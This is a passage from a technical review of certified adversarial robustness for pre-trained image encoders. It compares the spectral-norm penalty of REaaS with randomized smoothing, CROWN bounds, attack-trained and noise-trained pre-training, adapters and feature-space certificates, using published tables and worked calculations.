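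| Tiny-ImageNet, labels | STL10 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.114 |

The penalty gave the highest ACR in all 18 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Training on attacks raised ACR by at most 0.019. Labels had no consistent effect on the penalised encoders. They helped on CIFAR-10 with CROWN, for example, but hurt on STL10 with smoothing.

The certified perturbations are still small. A radius of 0.171 covers a change of 44 brightness levels to a single colour value. Converted to an ℓ∞ radius, it covers a change of only 0.8 levels to every value at once. Many of the attacks in the previous sections could change every value by up to 8 levels.

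### A plain encoder with noise on the image

Qu and colleagues also tested the ordinary encoder service, in which the client smooths the image instead of the features. The encoder in this test was plain MoCo. Comparing it with the smoothing results above gives a very different picture of the penalty:

| Pre-training data | Task | Plain, noise on features | Plain, noise on image | Penalised, noise on features | Penalised compared with plain, noise on image |
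|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.171 | +9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN | 0.011 | 0.226 | 0.275 | +22% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | STL10 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 0.143 | +7% |
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.014 | 0.155 | 0.173 | +12% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 0.007 | 0.244 | 0.278 | +14% |
| STL10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.033 | +106% |

On CIFAR-10, with Tiny-ImageNet pre-training, moving the noise from the features to the image raised the plain encoder's ACR about eightfold without changing its weights. The penalised encoder's ACR was only 9% higher than the plain encoder's with image noise. In their introduction, Qu and colleagues highlight the SVHN result, an increase from 0.011 to 0.275, but the plain encoder reaches 0.226 with noise on the image. If the client certifies its head with CROWN instead of smoothing, the penalised encoder beats the plain encoder with image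 noise in three of the six settings and loses in the other three.

The two routes differ so much for a plain encoder because only smoothing the features needs a bound on the encoder's sensitivity. When the noise is added to the image, averaging over it limits how fast the vote can change, however large the network's Lipschitz constant is. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, for scores between 0 and 1, the averaged score of any class changes by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of perturbation, which is 0.8 when σ = 0.5.

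Smoothing certifies only the vote, so this doesn't show that the plain encoder itself was robust. Qu and colleagues report no attacks on their classifiers, so the plain encoder's low ACR with noise on the features could reflect real sensitivity, loose bounds or both. The RoCL results are weak evidence of loose bounds. In Kim and colleagues' tests, RoCL made a ResNet-18 much harder to fool, but here its certificates are barely larger than plain MoCo's. However, the encoder here is far smaller and may have gained less from RoCL.

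The exception is Tiny-ImageNet, where the penalised encoder's ACR is twice that of the plain encoder with image noise. One possible reason is that the standard smoothing certificate requires the top label to win more than half the votes, which is hard with 200 classes. If the top label gets 40% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the standard formula certifies nothing, but a fuller formula that uses both shares, (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), gives a radius of 0.26 with σ = 0.5. On a sample of ImageNet images at that noise level, Delattre and colleagues found an average radius of 1.28 with the fuller formula and 0.59 with the standard one. Qu and colleagues used the standard formula for both services, so the fuller one might raise the penalised encoder's ACR too.

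### What the penalty is worth to a client

The penalty helps most when clients can make only a few queries. On CIFAR-10, the plain encoder reaches an ACR of 0.020 with two queries per test image and 0.157 with 100,000. The penalised encoder reaches 0.171 with two queries.

Using fewer noisy copies reduces the difference in query count but lowers the plain encoder's ACR. With 100 copies per image, the plain encoder's ACR was roughly half the penalised encoder's on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL10, and the client would still make 50 times as many queries.

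Clients can also save queries by training the head on clean images instead of noisy ones. Qu and colleagues tried this, still certifying each test image with 100,000 noisy copies, and the ACR fell from 0.157 to 0.106 on CIFAR-10, from 0.226 to 0.155 on SVHN and from 0.134 to 0.088 on STL10.

The penalty matters less to a client that has a copy of the encoder and plenty of computing power. The client can run the noisy copies through it on its own machines, without any queries, and can then expect a plain encoder to give most of the same ACR on CIFAR-10 or STL10.

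### The missing experiment

Qu and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared the services: the encoder and the place where the client adds noise. To separate these effects, we would need four results. For CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet pre-training, the paper gives three:

| Encoder | Noise on features | Noise on image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MoCo | 0.020 | 0.157 |
| MoCo with the penalty | 0.171 | No result |

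They could have filled the gap with the encoder and code they already had, by freezing the penalised encoder, training a head on noisy images and certifying it with 100,000 noisy copies per test image. An ACR well above 0.157 would mean that the penalty also makes predictions more stable under noise. An ACR near 0.157 would suggest that the penalty's main benefit is a proof that takes less computation. A lower ACR would mean that the penalty reduces accuracy that image smoothing could otherwise use.

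The penalty plausibly adds some certified robustness. Delattre and colleagues point out that a score with Lipschitz constant L has variance at most σ²L² under Gaussian noise. With σ = 0.25, the standard deviation is at most 0.5 for L = 2 and at most 8 for L = 32. Scores that vary less can produce more one-sided votes and therefore larger certified radii. However, a head trained on noisy images can learn to rely on the features that noise affects least, so the plain encoder may already have some of this benefit.

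The closest result in the paper comes from a test in which the client has full access to the encoder, fine-tunes it together with the head on noisy images, and then smooths the image. This gave an ACR of 0.188 on CIFAR-10, 0.302 on SVHN and 0.151 on STL10, which is 20%, 34% and 13% above the frozen plain encoder with noise on the image. This result can't replace the missing experiment, because fine-tuning may account for the whole improvement and may also undo the effect of the penalty. But a frozen penalised encoder probably wouldn't do much better than one fine-tuned for this kind of noise.

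Delattre and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a CIFAR-10 classifier designed to have a Lipschitz constant L of at most 5. They trained it on images with noise of σ = 0.4 and certified it in three ways. The first used the Lipschitz constant alone, dividing the gap between the top two scores by √2·L. The second averaged the classifier's outputs over 10,000 noisy copies of each image and used only the limit that the noise puts on how fast this average can change. The third used the same averaging but combined both limits. The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

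| Certificate | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 40.0% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 9.2% | 0.004 s |
| Smoothing | 47.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.9 s |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 21.9% | 13.5% | 0.9 s |

For this network, the first two methods were never more than about 9 percentage points apart, and each did better at some radii. The plain MoCo encoder's ACR, by contrast, depended heavily on where the client added noise. This fits the view that limiting a network's sensitivity lets a deterministic proof that takes little compute roughly match smoothing.

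Using both limits worked best at every radius. At the most favourable noise level, the smoothed network's Lipschitz bound is 21% lower than with either limit alone, which makes the certified radius about 26% larger. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends this approach with a Lipschitz constant measured near each image. Such a certificate might give a penalised encoder a larger radius than either route that Qu and colleagues considered. The evidence is indirect, however, because Delattre and colleagues used a non-standard smoothing formula and a network with a built-in limit on the whole classifier.

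### Did the choice of noise levels hurt the baselines?

Qu and colleagues say they chose their five σ values, from 0.125 to 1, so that the best ACR for each service did not fall at either end. They don't say whether this also held for each pre-training method, so the range may suit the penalised encoder better than the others.

The concern arises because MoCo's loss doesn't fix the length of the feature vectors, while the penalty tends to shrink them. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify a feature-space radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 3.8 at the highest noise level. If a plain encoder's features were so spread out that a typical decision boundary lay 20 units away, smoothing couldn't certify most of that distance.

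CROWN has no such limit, since it needs no σ and its feature-space radius grows with the scale of the features, yet the gap between the plain and penalised encoders is just as large. On CIFAR-10, with unlabelled Tiny-ImageNet pre-training, the penalty multiplied ACR by 11.5 with CROWN and by 8.6 with smoothing. This ratio was larger with CROWN in seven of the nine settings. If a poor range of σ were the main cause of the gap, we would expect the ratio to be smaller with CROWN.

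The two methods agree because the server converts both kinds of feature-space radius with the same bounds on the encoder. If those bounds are large, the final radius is small whichever method the client chose. A wider range of σ might have helped the plain encoders somewhat, but the range tested can't explain the CROWN results.

The choice of σ matters more for the narrow lead over image smoothing. At the default σ of 0.5, the penalised encoder's ACR on CIFAR-10 was 0.153, slightly below the plain encoder's 0.157 when noise of the same σ was added to the image. The penalised encoder's 9% lead appears only with the best noise level for each, although equal values of σ are not really comparable here.

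Qu and colleagues report one value per setting and no measure of variation between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier three times at each of three noise levels and found standard deviations in ACR of about 0.002 or less. If the variation here is similar, a difference of 0.014 is probably real. But pre-training adds another source of variation, so the smaller differences need more caution.

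### The cost in accuracy

The penalty's weight λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When Qu and colleagues varied λ for an encoder pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius (ACR) rose and then fell as λ increased, both with CROWN and with smoothing. The ACR is low at small λ because the certified radii are short, and at large λ because too many images are misclassified.

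They used the same default λ for the other datasets. This is encouraging for a provider, who has to choose λ before knowing what its customers will do.

The paper shows clean accuracy only as the starting point of its certified-accuracy curves and gives no figures for it in the text or tables, so it is hard to tell precisely how much the penalty lowers it. The encoder-stealing test provides indirect evidence of the original encoder's accuracy, since a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a copied encoder was 62.3% accurate. If the original was about as accurate, and misclassified images count as having zero radius, an ACR of 0.138 corresponds to an average radius of about 0.22 on correctly classified images.

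The missing figures matter because the constant classifier that Sun and colleagues use to criticise ACR would score 3.8σ/10 = 0.19 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 on the image. None of the CIFAR-10 results at 32 by 32 pixels in Qu and colleagues' paper is higher, not even the 0.188 from fine-tuning the whole network.

The penalised encoder with noise on the features had higher certified accuracy than the plain encoder with noise on the image when perturbations were small, but the difference was much smaller for large perturbations. This is somewhat reassuring, because a constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10, even at the smallest perturbations. The penalised encoder's lead in ACR therefore comes mostly from correctly classifying more images with small certified radii, which is probably what most customers would prefer.

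But these curves don't isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy. Noise on the image can hide details the encoder needs, and adding noise to the features avoids this because the encoder has already processed a clean image. Part of the lead at small perturbations may therefore come from where the client adds noise. A direct comparison would include the accuracy of unsmoothed heads on plain and penalised encoders, along with certified accuracy at a few fixed radii.

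### Full access and image size

REaaS does well against full access to the encoder, which Qu and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what a client could achieve. With CROWN, access to the whole network raised ACR from REaaS's 0.138 to 0.157 on CIFAR-10, from 0.258 to 0.286 on SVHN and from 0.090 to 0.102 on STL10. With smoothing and fine-tuning, the gains were between 6% and 10%.

But these figures are upper bounds only for the encoder and training methods they tried. Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562 for a ResNet-110 trained directly on noisy CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, three times the 0.188 that the small encoder reached after fine-tuning on noise. The ResNet-110's certified accuracy was 57.6% at a radius of 0.25 and 23.7% at 1. It did not have to transfer features from another dataset, but much of the difference probably comes from the network itself. For a provider with enough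 computing power, a better architecture may therefore matter more than removing the last 10% of loss from the REaaS interface.

The size of the client's images also affects ACR, but mainly by changing the units of the radius. The table gives Qu and colleagues' results for resized CIFAR-10 images. Its last two columns correct for the change of units by halving the radii for the largest images and doubling those for the smallest.

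| Client's image size | ACR with CROWN | ACR with smoothing | Corrected, CROWN | Corrected, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.164 | 0.136 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.138 | 0.153 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.303 | 0.305 | 0.152 | 0.153 |

The uncorrected ACR rises about fourfold from the smallest images to the largest. After the correction, the values differ by at most about 20%, with no consistent trend. An ACR of 0.3 on larger images is therefore not evidence of a more robust classifier, and comparisons between papers should use the same image size.

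### Later work

There appears to be no published replication of these results, no public code for the penalty and no later paper that uses REaaS as a baseline, though such work may exist. The paper does not test larger image encoders. Yang and colleagues later applied a penalty of their own to ResNets, but they measured robustness with attacks and did not compute certificates.

Other researchers have certified larger encoders in different ways. *CertViT* (2023) lowers the Lipschitz bounds of vision transformers after pre-training. *Certifying Adapters* (2024) uses pre-trained ResNets and transformers, and compares its results with smoothing methods.

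*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies CLIP and two other large image encoders without changing their weights. The method adds noise to the image, not to its features, and averages the resulting feature vectors. It guarantees that the averaged features of a perturbed image stay similar in direction to the original features of the clean image. The guarantee depends on how well the encoder preserves that direction under random noise. For example, if the average cosine similarity is 0.9 and the noise level σ is 0.25, no perturbation of size up to 0.24 can reduce the similarity below 0.5.

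This needs no bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so it avoids the problem that the spectral-norm penalty addresses. Xia and colleagues add a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction network after it to make the encoder less affected by noise. They don't mention REaaS in their survey of certified defences, and they don't test a spectral-norm penalty. The guarantee has a limitation that REaaS does not share, because averaging over noise changes the features even without an attack. In the example, the guaranteed similarity therefore starts at 0.9 rather than 1, and a head that needs more precise features than that would get no certificate.

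## Do encoders trained on attacks or noise also earn larger certificates?

Training on attacks barely enlarged the certificates in Qu and colleagues' experiments. RoCL, which adds attacked images to contrastive pre-training, raised the average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 only from 0.020 to 0.024 when the client smoothed the features. Other researchers measured much larger gains from training on attacks or noise. They added noise to the image when certifying, so they needed no bound on how much the encoder can amplify a perturbation.

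### Fine-tuning MoCo on attacks without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, started from a public ResNet-50 encoder that had spent 200 epochs learning from ImageNet with MoCo v2, a later version of MoCo. They trained it for ten more epochs on clean and attacked images together, and compared three attacks:

- The untargeted attack moves an image's features as far as it can from the clean ones.
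- The targeted attack moves them towards the features of a different image.
- The loss-based attack raises MoCo's contrastive loss over the whole batch.

They then froze each encoder and trained a linear head on noisy ImageNet photographs. They certified the combined classifier by randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25, using 200 test photographs and 100,000 noisy copies of each. The clean accuracies in the table come from separate heads trained on clean photographs.

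| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Average radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.4% | 0.563 |
| MoCo v2, targeted attack | 60.2% | 0.730 |
| MoCo v2, untargeted attack | 59.9% | 0.752 |
| MoCo v2, loss-based attack | 57.2% | 0.775 |
| AMDIM, no attacks | 62.3% | 0.683 |
| Supervised ResNet-50, no attacks | 74.1% | 0.389 |

(Petrov and Kwiatkowska print the radii as percentages. The table assumes that 56.3% means 0.563.)

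Fine-tuning on attacks raised the average certified radius by 30% to 38%, but this average ignores the loss of accuracy because it leaves out misclassified images. The standard average certified radius (ACR) counts those images as zero. If the heads trained on noise were as accurate as those in the table, the standard ACR would rise from about 0.38 to 0.44 or 0.45, a gain of 16% to 19%. The true gain may be larger, because noise probably makes the plain encoder lose more accuracy than the fine-tuned ones.

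AMDIM, another self-supervised method, is trained without attacks, yet it closes nearly three-quarters of the gap in average certified radius between plain MoCo v2 and the targeted version. Its clean accuracy is also higher than that of all three fine-tuned encoders. But its features are easy to move. Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured feature movement as a percentile of the distances between the features of different images, so the scale of the features doesn't matter. A five-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, typically moved AMDIM's features further than the distance between 81% of image pairs. For PixPro, a third self-supervised method, the figure was 14%, but its average certified radius was only 0.541, so withstanding a short attack and earning a large certificate under noise are evidently different properties.

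Fine-tuning on attacks did reduce feature movement. After 50 attack steps with the same limit, the percentile was 99.9 for all the ordinary encoders. For the fine-tuned encoders, it was 75 with the targeted attack, 30 with the untargeted attack and 3 with the loss-based attack. The order is the same for certified radius and reversed for clean accuracy.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also mention RVCL, which Wang and Liu developed at about the same time to evaluate contrastive encoders without labels. It would be a useful second test of these encoders.

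### A radius close to the ceiling

In the paper's most striking result, fine-tuning on attacks tripled certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935. That is almost the largest radius the test could certify. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here. If one copy gets a different label, the radius falls to about 0.935, and if two do, it falls to about 0.92.

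Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.935 is therefore roughly the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with at most one dissenting vote in 100,000. The fine-tuned encoders produce such near-unanimous votes three times as often. This is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that their certificates are three times as large or that three times as many images have one. Repeating the test with σ = 0.5, where the largest certifiable radius is about 1.9, would show whether the advantage continues at larger radii.

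The test also used only 200 photographs, so a certified accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a tripling from 10% to 30%, which would mean 60 certified images instead of 20. The differences between the three attacks are much smaller, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska don't treat them as important.

These radii are also not directly comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, who used images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet encoders usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, where the same change to every value has seven times the ℓ2 length. By this measure, a radius of 0.935 on an ImageNet photograph corresponds to about 0.13 on a 32 by 32 image. A radius of 0.935 covers changing every value in the photograph at once by only 0.6 brightness levels.

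### Larger certificates from a more easily fooled encoder

Petrov and Kwiatkowska repeated the fine-tuning on MoCo v3, which uses a small vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell only from 68.6% to between 65.3% and 67.9%, while the average certified radius rose from 0.132 to between 0.306 and 0.385.

But the encoder became easier to fool with an impersonation attack. This attack alters a photograph of a cat until its features resemble those of a particular dog, or the reverse, and needs access only to the encoder. Ten attack steps fooled a linear head on the original MoCo v3 encoder 52% of the time and heads on the fine-tuned encoders 75% to 78% of the time. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that their learning rate may have been too low.

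The results for MoCo v2 were better, but they depended on the number of attack steps. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of a three-step attack from 34% to between 15% and 19%. With a 50-step attack, the rate was 76% for the original encoder and 72% to 76% for the fine-tuned ones.

These attacks do not contradict the certificates, because they fooled a head that classified one image at a time, whereas the certificates cover a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Someone who downloads an encoder for its certified radius but skips the vote to save time gets no guarantee and may get a less robust classifier.

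MAE had the highest radius among the transformers, at 0.428. It is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, and it had no training on attacks. The comparison favours MAE because its network is much larger, but the result suggests that choosing a different pre-training task can matter as much as adding attacks.

### Pre-training on noise

A smoothing certificate depends on how often the classifier correctly labels noisy copies of an image. Developers can train for this directly by adding random noise to the training images, which takes far less computation than searching for the worst perturbation. The encoder then learns to limit the average effect of noise, and the smoothing theorem converts the classifier's vote over the noisy copies into a worst-case guarantee.

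Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, tested how well this carries over to a new task. (They are a different group from Qu and colleagues, who designed REaaS.) They pre-trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, then adapted it to CIFAR-10. They compared pre-training on clean images, on images with noise of σ = 0.25, and on a mixture of clean images and several noise levels. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25.

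| Pre-training | Training on CIFAR-10 | Whole network trained | Head only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 97.8% / 10.1% | 94.3% / 10.1% |
| Clean | Noisy | 77.6% / 69.4% | 23.8% / 16.5% |
| Noisy | Clean | 94.4% / 21.6% | 84.8% / 65.9% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 83.1% / 72.6% | 77.9% / 72.6% |
| Mixed | Clean | 98.0% / 71.4% | 96.0% / 67.3% |

Mixed-noise pre-training raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10.1%, about what guessing would give, to 71.4%, even though the fine-tuning images were all clean. A customer who wanted a smoothing certificate would normally fine-tune on noise, which gives 69.4% with an ordinary encoder. Compared with that, mixed-noise pre-training adds only 2 percentage points of certified accuracy, but it also avoids a large loss of clean accuracy.

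Pre-training matters much more when the encoder stays frozen. A head trained on noisy images reaches 16.5% with the clean encoder and 72.6% with the noisy one. The clean encoder's features for noisy images apparently contain too little information for a linear head to recover the label.

By contrast, Qu and colleagues' frozen plain encoder, with a head trained on noisy images, came close to the penalised encoder's ACR. Their encoder had only five layers and their head had two hidden layers, and either difference could explain the better result. Image size may explain why the plain MoCo v2 encoder also did fairly well in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's test. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph leaves a 32 by 32 image and reduces noise of σ = 0.25 to about 0.036. The same noise hides much more of the detail in an image that starts at 32 by 32.

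The frozen encoders of Qiu and colleagues also compare well with the penalised encoder in REaaS, whose ACR on CIFAR-10 was between about 0.14 and 0.17. Certified accuracy never rises with the radius, so 67.3% at a radius of 0.25 implies an ACR of at least 0.25 × 0.673 ≈ 0.17. However, their network is far larger, was trained on more than ten times as many images, and has to process 100,000 noisy copies of each test image.

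The 98.0% and the 71.4% come from two different ways of using the network. A single pass classifies 98.0% of clean images correctly but provides no certificate. The majority vote provides certificates but labels only 85.5% of images correctly. So although Qiu and colleagues say that their method doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy, anyone who wants certificates still gives up about 12 percentage points of it.

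Their best single network had a certified accuracy of 80.1% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 74.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison, but at a radius of 1 it had only 31.6%, compared with 39.8%. On CIFAR-100, one epoch of clean fine-tuning gave 41.9% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 33.6% for the best network trained from scratch on noise.

The gains from mixed-noise pre-training disappeared when the network used batch normalisation, as most ResNets do. After clean fine-tuning, its certified accuracy was only 12.3%. During pre-training, batch normalisation computes means and standard deviations over clean and noisy images together. Fine-tuning on clean images alone changes those statistics, so the network has to adjust to differently scaled features. Layer normalisation avoids this shift because it computes statistics for each image separately. A customer who keeps the encoder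 and its stored statistics frozen should not see this shift either.

### Learning to remove the noise

*Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduces DMAE, a self-supervised pre-training method that uses noise. DMAE adds noise of σ = 0.25 to an ImageNet image, hides 75% of its patches and trains a transformer to reconstruct the clean image. The encoder receives only the remaining noisy patches, and a smaller decoder reconstructs the whole image. To keep the reconstruction error low, the encoder has to separate the image's content from the noise. Wu and colleagues discard the decoder after pre-training.

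They fine-tuned the encoder on noisy, labelled ImageNet photographs and added a loss term that encourages similar predictions for all noisy copies of the same photograph. They certified 1,000 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The larger version, ViT-L (304 million weights), reached a certified accuracy of 64.6% at a radius of 1, compared with 37% for the original smoothed ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues (26 million weights).

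Denoising alone can't explain most of that gap, because the ResNet is much smaller and had no self-supervised pre-training. *Certifying Adapters* lists a fairer comparison, a ViT-L with a different kind of self-supervised pre-training and ordinary training on noise. That model's certified accuracy at the same radius is 51.8%. The remaining difference of about 13 percentage points combines the effects of denoising during pre-training and the extra loss during fine-tuning.

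Wu and colleagues' DMAE did especially well at large radii. Its certified accuracy was 73.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.5% at a radius of 2. A system with 857 million weights, which cleans the image with a diffusion model (a large generative network) before classifying it, reached 71.1% and 29.5%.

### Why the certificate decides which training helps

Training on attacks or noise changes the function an encoder computes, but a bound on the encoder's sensitivity also depends on the weights used to compute that function. For example, suppose two neurons both compute max(0, 10t) from an input t, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so neither attacks nor noise can change it.

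The bounds are much looser. For inputs within ρ of zero, CROWN has to replace the first neuron with an upper line and the second with a lower line, which gives an output range of −10ρ to 10ρ. The product of the two layers' spectral norms is 20, which gives an even looser bound. Since the features never move, a penalty on feature movement has nothing to reduce here, but the spectral-norm penalty would shrink the weights and tighten both bounds.

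In real encoders, neurons and layers cancel only partially, but the effect is the same. This could explain RoCL's small scores in REaaS, where both of the client's options rely on CROWN's bounds on the encoder, even when the client smooths the features. An encoder can become harder to fool without those bounds getting much tighter.

By contrast, when the image is smoothed, the certified radius for a given σ depends only on how one-sided the vote is, not on the weights. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 55% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.03, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 0.58. An encoder's small layer norms therefore don't increase this radius if its classifier still gives divided votes.

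The table shows which combinations researchers have tested. The results come from different networks and datasets, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

| Change to pre-training | Certificate from bounds on the encoder | Certificate from noise on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm penalty | ACR 6 to 45 times as large (Qu and colleagues) | Apparently untested |
| Attacked images | ACR higher by at most 0.019 (Qu and colleagues) | Average radius 30% to 38% larger with MoCo v2 (Petrov and Kwiatkowska) |
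| Noisy images | Apparently untested | Certified accuracy up from 16.5% to 72.6% with a frozen encoder (Qiu and colleagues) |

The explanation fits these results, but no one has tested it directly. RoCL may have done badly in REaaS partly because Qu and colleagues used a five-layer encoder, while Petrov and Kwiatkowska fine-tuned a ResNet-50. To rule this out, someone would have to certify the same attack-trained encoder both ways. The five-layer encoder would be more practical, since CROWN's bounds are loose and slow to compute on a ResNet-50.

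### Adding a small module to a frozen encoder

A customer who plans to smooth the image anyway may not need a specially pre-trained encoder. *Certifying Adapters* leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged and trains a small module, the adapter, on noisy images. The classifier adds the adapter's output to the encoder's features and passes the sum to a linear head. The guarantee is the ordinary smoothing certificate for this combined network. For ViT-L, the adapter adds about 0.3 million weights to the original 304 million.

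The table compares ViT-L networks by their certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noise | 70.2% | 51.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 17.0% |
| DMAE, fine-tuned on noise | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Frozen encoder with adapter | 75.4% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 36.7% | 23.9% |

The adapter matches DMAE up to a radius of 1.5. Its lead is at most 1.8 percentage points, and the standard error with 500 test photographs is about 2 points. At radii of 2 and 3, DMAE is ahead by about 4 to 5 points. Pre-training on noise therefore seems to help most when the customer needs large radii, which require heavy noise. The adapter learned the same ImageNet classes as the encoder, so this comparison does not test transfer to a new task.

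The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper are hard to interpret because it doesn't specify the image size at which noise was added. With a smaller transformer, ViT-B, the adapter's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 92.8%, compared with 36.1% for DMAE. If the noise was added after the images were enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 would correspond to only 0.14 on the original images, which could explain most of the gap.

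The paper also tests adapters on ResNet-110, where they raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.25 from 7.6% to 43.8%. The adapter in this test is the convolutional part of a ResNet-18, which has several times as many weights as ResNet-110, so much of the improvement may come from training a larger second network on noise. The paper gives no running times, but each ImageNet certificate requires 10,000 passes through the encoder and adapter.

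### Certifying the features of a frozen encoder

Xia and colleagues also leave the encoder frozen in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, but they certify the direction of its features, averaged over noisy copies of the image. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image, and let S = (1 + c)/2. For any perturbation of size up to ε, the averaged features then have a cosine similarity to the original clean features of at least

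2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

This has the same form as Cohen and colleagues' certificate, with S in place of the top label's probability. The substitution works because S, like a probability, is an average of values between 0 and 1.

Ordinary encoders have small guarantees. With σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP. For two other encoders trained on images and text, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, it was 0.134 and 0.009. Adding the method's denoiser and correction network raised the radius to 0.455 for CLIP, 0.514 for SigLIP 2 and 0.363 for EVA-CLIP. The encoders ranked in the same order as before, so pre-training still matters with these additions.

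To certify a label, Xia and colleagues calculate how far the features can turn before another class scores higher. Suppose the clean features have cosine similarity a to the predicted class's vector and b to a competitor's, and the two class vectors have cosine similarity ρ to each other. The label can't switch to that competitor while the similarity between the clean and perturbed features stays above

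√(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

With a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and ρ = 0, the threshold is √0.82 ≈ 0.91. Raising b to 0.6 raises the threshold to 0.99, which allows almost no movement. The certificate's size therefore depends on both how well the head separates the classes and how stable the features are.

On 50 ImageNet classes with σ = 0.5, this certificate gave average radii of 0.82 for CLIP and 1.14 for SigLIP 2. Ordinary smoothing of the same repaired encoders gave 0.83 and 1.23. The comparison may slightly favour feature certificates, because Xia and colleagues describe using a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing but the estimated value of S for their own method. CLIP's average radius was 0.34 without the two added networks and 0.73 with only the denoiser.

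The certificates were much smaller for matching photographs with captions. CLIP's average radius for the top-ranked caption was at most 0.10, because many captions describe similar scenes and their feature vectors lie close together.

Computing a certificate takes far longer than running a practical defence. In LLaVA, which answers questions about images, averaging features over eight noisy copies raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and using 64 copies raised it to 4.04 seconds. Eight copies are enough to defend against many attacks but far too few for a useful guarantee. The certificates use 10,000 copies, which would take about nine minutes per image at the same rate.

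### When the attacker changes the training examples

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeFCert, which covers a different threat. A customer gives a frozen CLIP encoder a few labelled examples of each class, and an attacker tampers with some of them. LeFCert's basic guarantee is that replacing up to T examples can't change the label predicted for an untouched test image.

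With ten examples per class, LeFCert measures how far the test image's features are from those of each example. It discards the four largest and four smallest distances, then adds the remaining two to a score that also uses the text features of the class name. An attacker who replaces three examples can shift the remaining distances by at most three places in the sorted list. This gives upper and lower bounds on every class's score, and the label is safe if the predicted class still wins in the worst case.

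On five-class tasks with three replaced examples, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 96% on CIFAR-FS, a dataset of small photographs, and 92% on Tiered-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. The attacker can replace an example with anything, so this guarantee does not depend on the encoder's sensitivity, and a provider would not improve it by penalising that sensitivity.

Sensitivity does matter in a variant called LeFCert-L, which limits each change to an ℓ2 size of 0.1. Lai and colleagues average the encoder's features over noisy copies of an image. If every feature vector has length one, the averaged encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ, whatever its weights. With σ = 1, a perturbation of size 0.1 can therefore move the averaged features by at most 0.08. The composition rule could use the same bound to certify a perturbed test image.

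A small Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself, because heavy noise also makes the features less informative. Accuracy without any tampering fell from 98% to 76% on CIFAR-FS and from 98% to 84% on Tiered-ImageNet. Cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model raised accuracy to 96% on Tiered-ImageNet but lowered it to 68% on CIFAR-FS. These figures come from 50 test images per dataset.

The bound also applies to the exact average, while Lai and colleagues estimate the average from 1,000 noisy copies. If the copies' features vary widely, the estimate could typically be off by about 0.03, which is large compared with a permitted movement of 0.08. Their algorithm for the bounds adds only the permitted movement, with no margin for this error.

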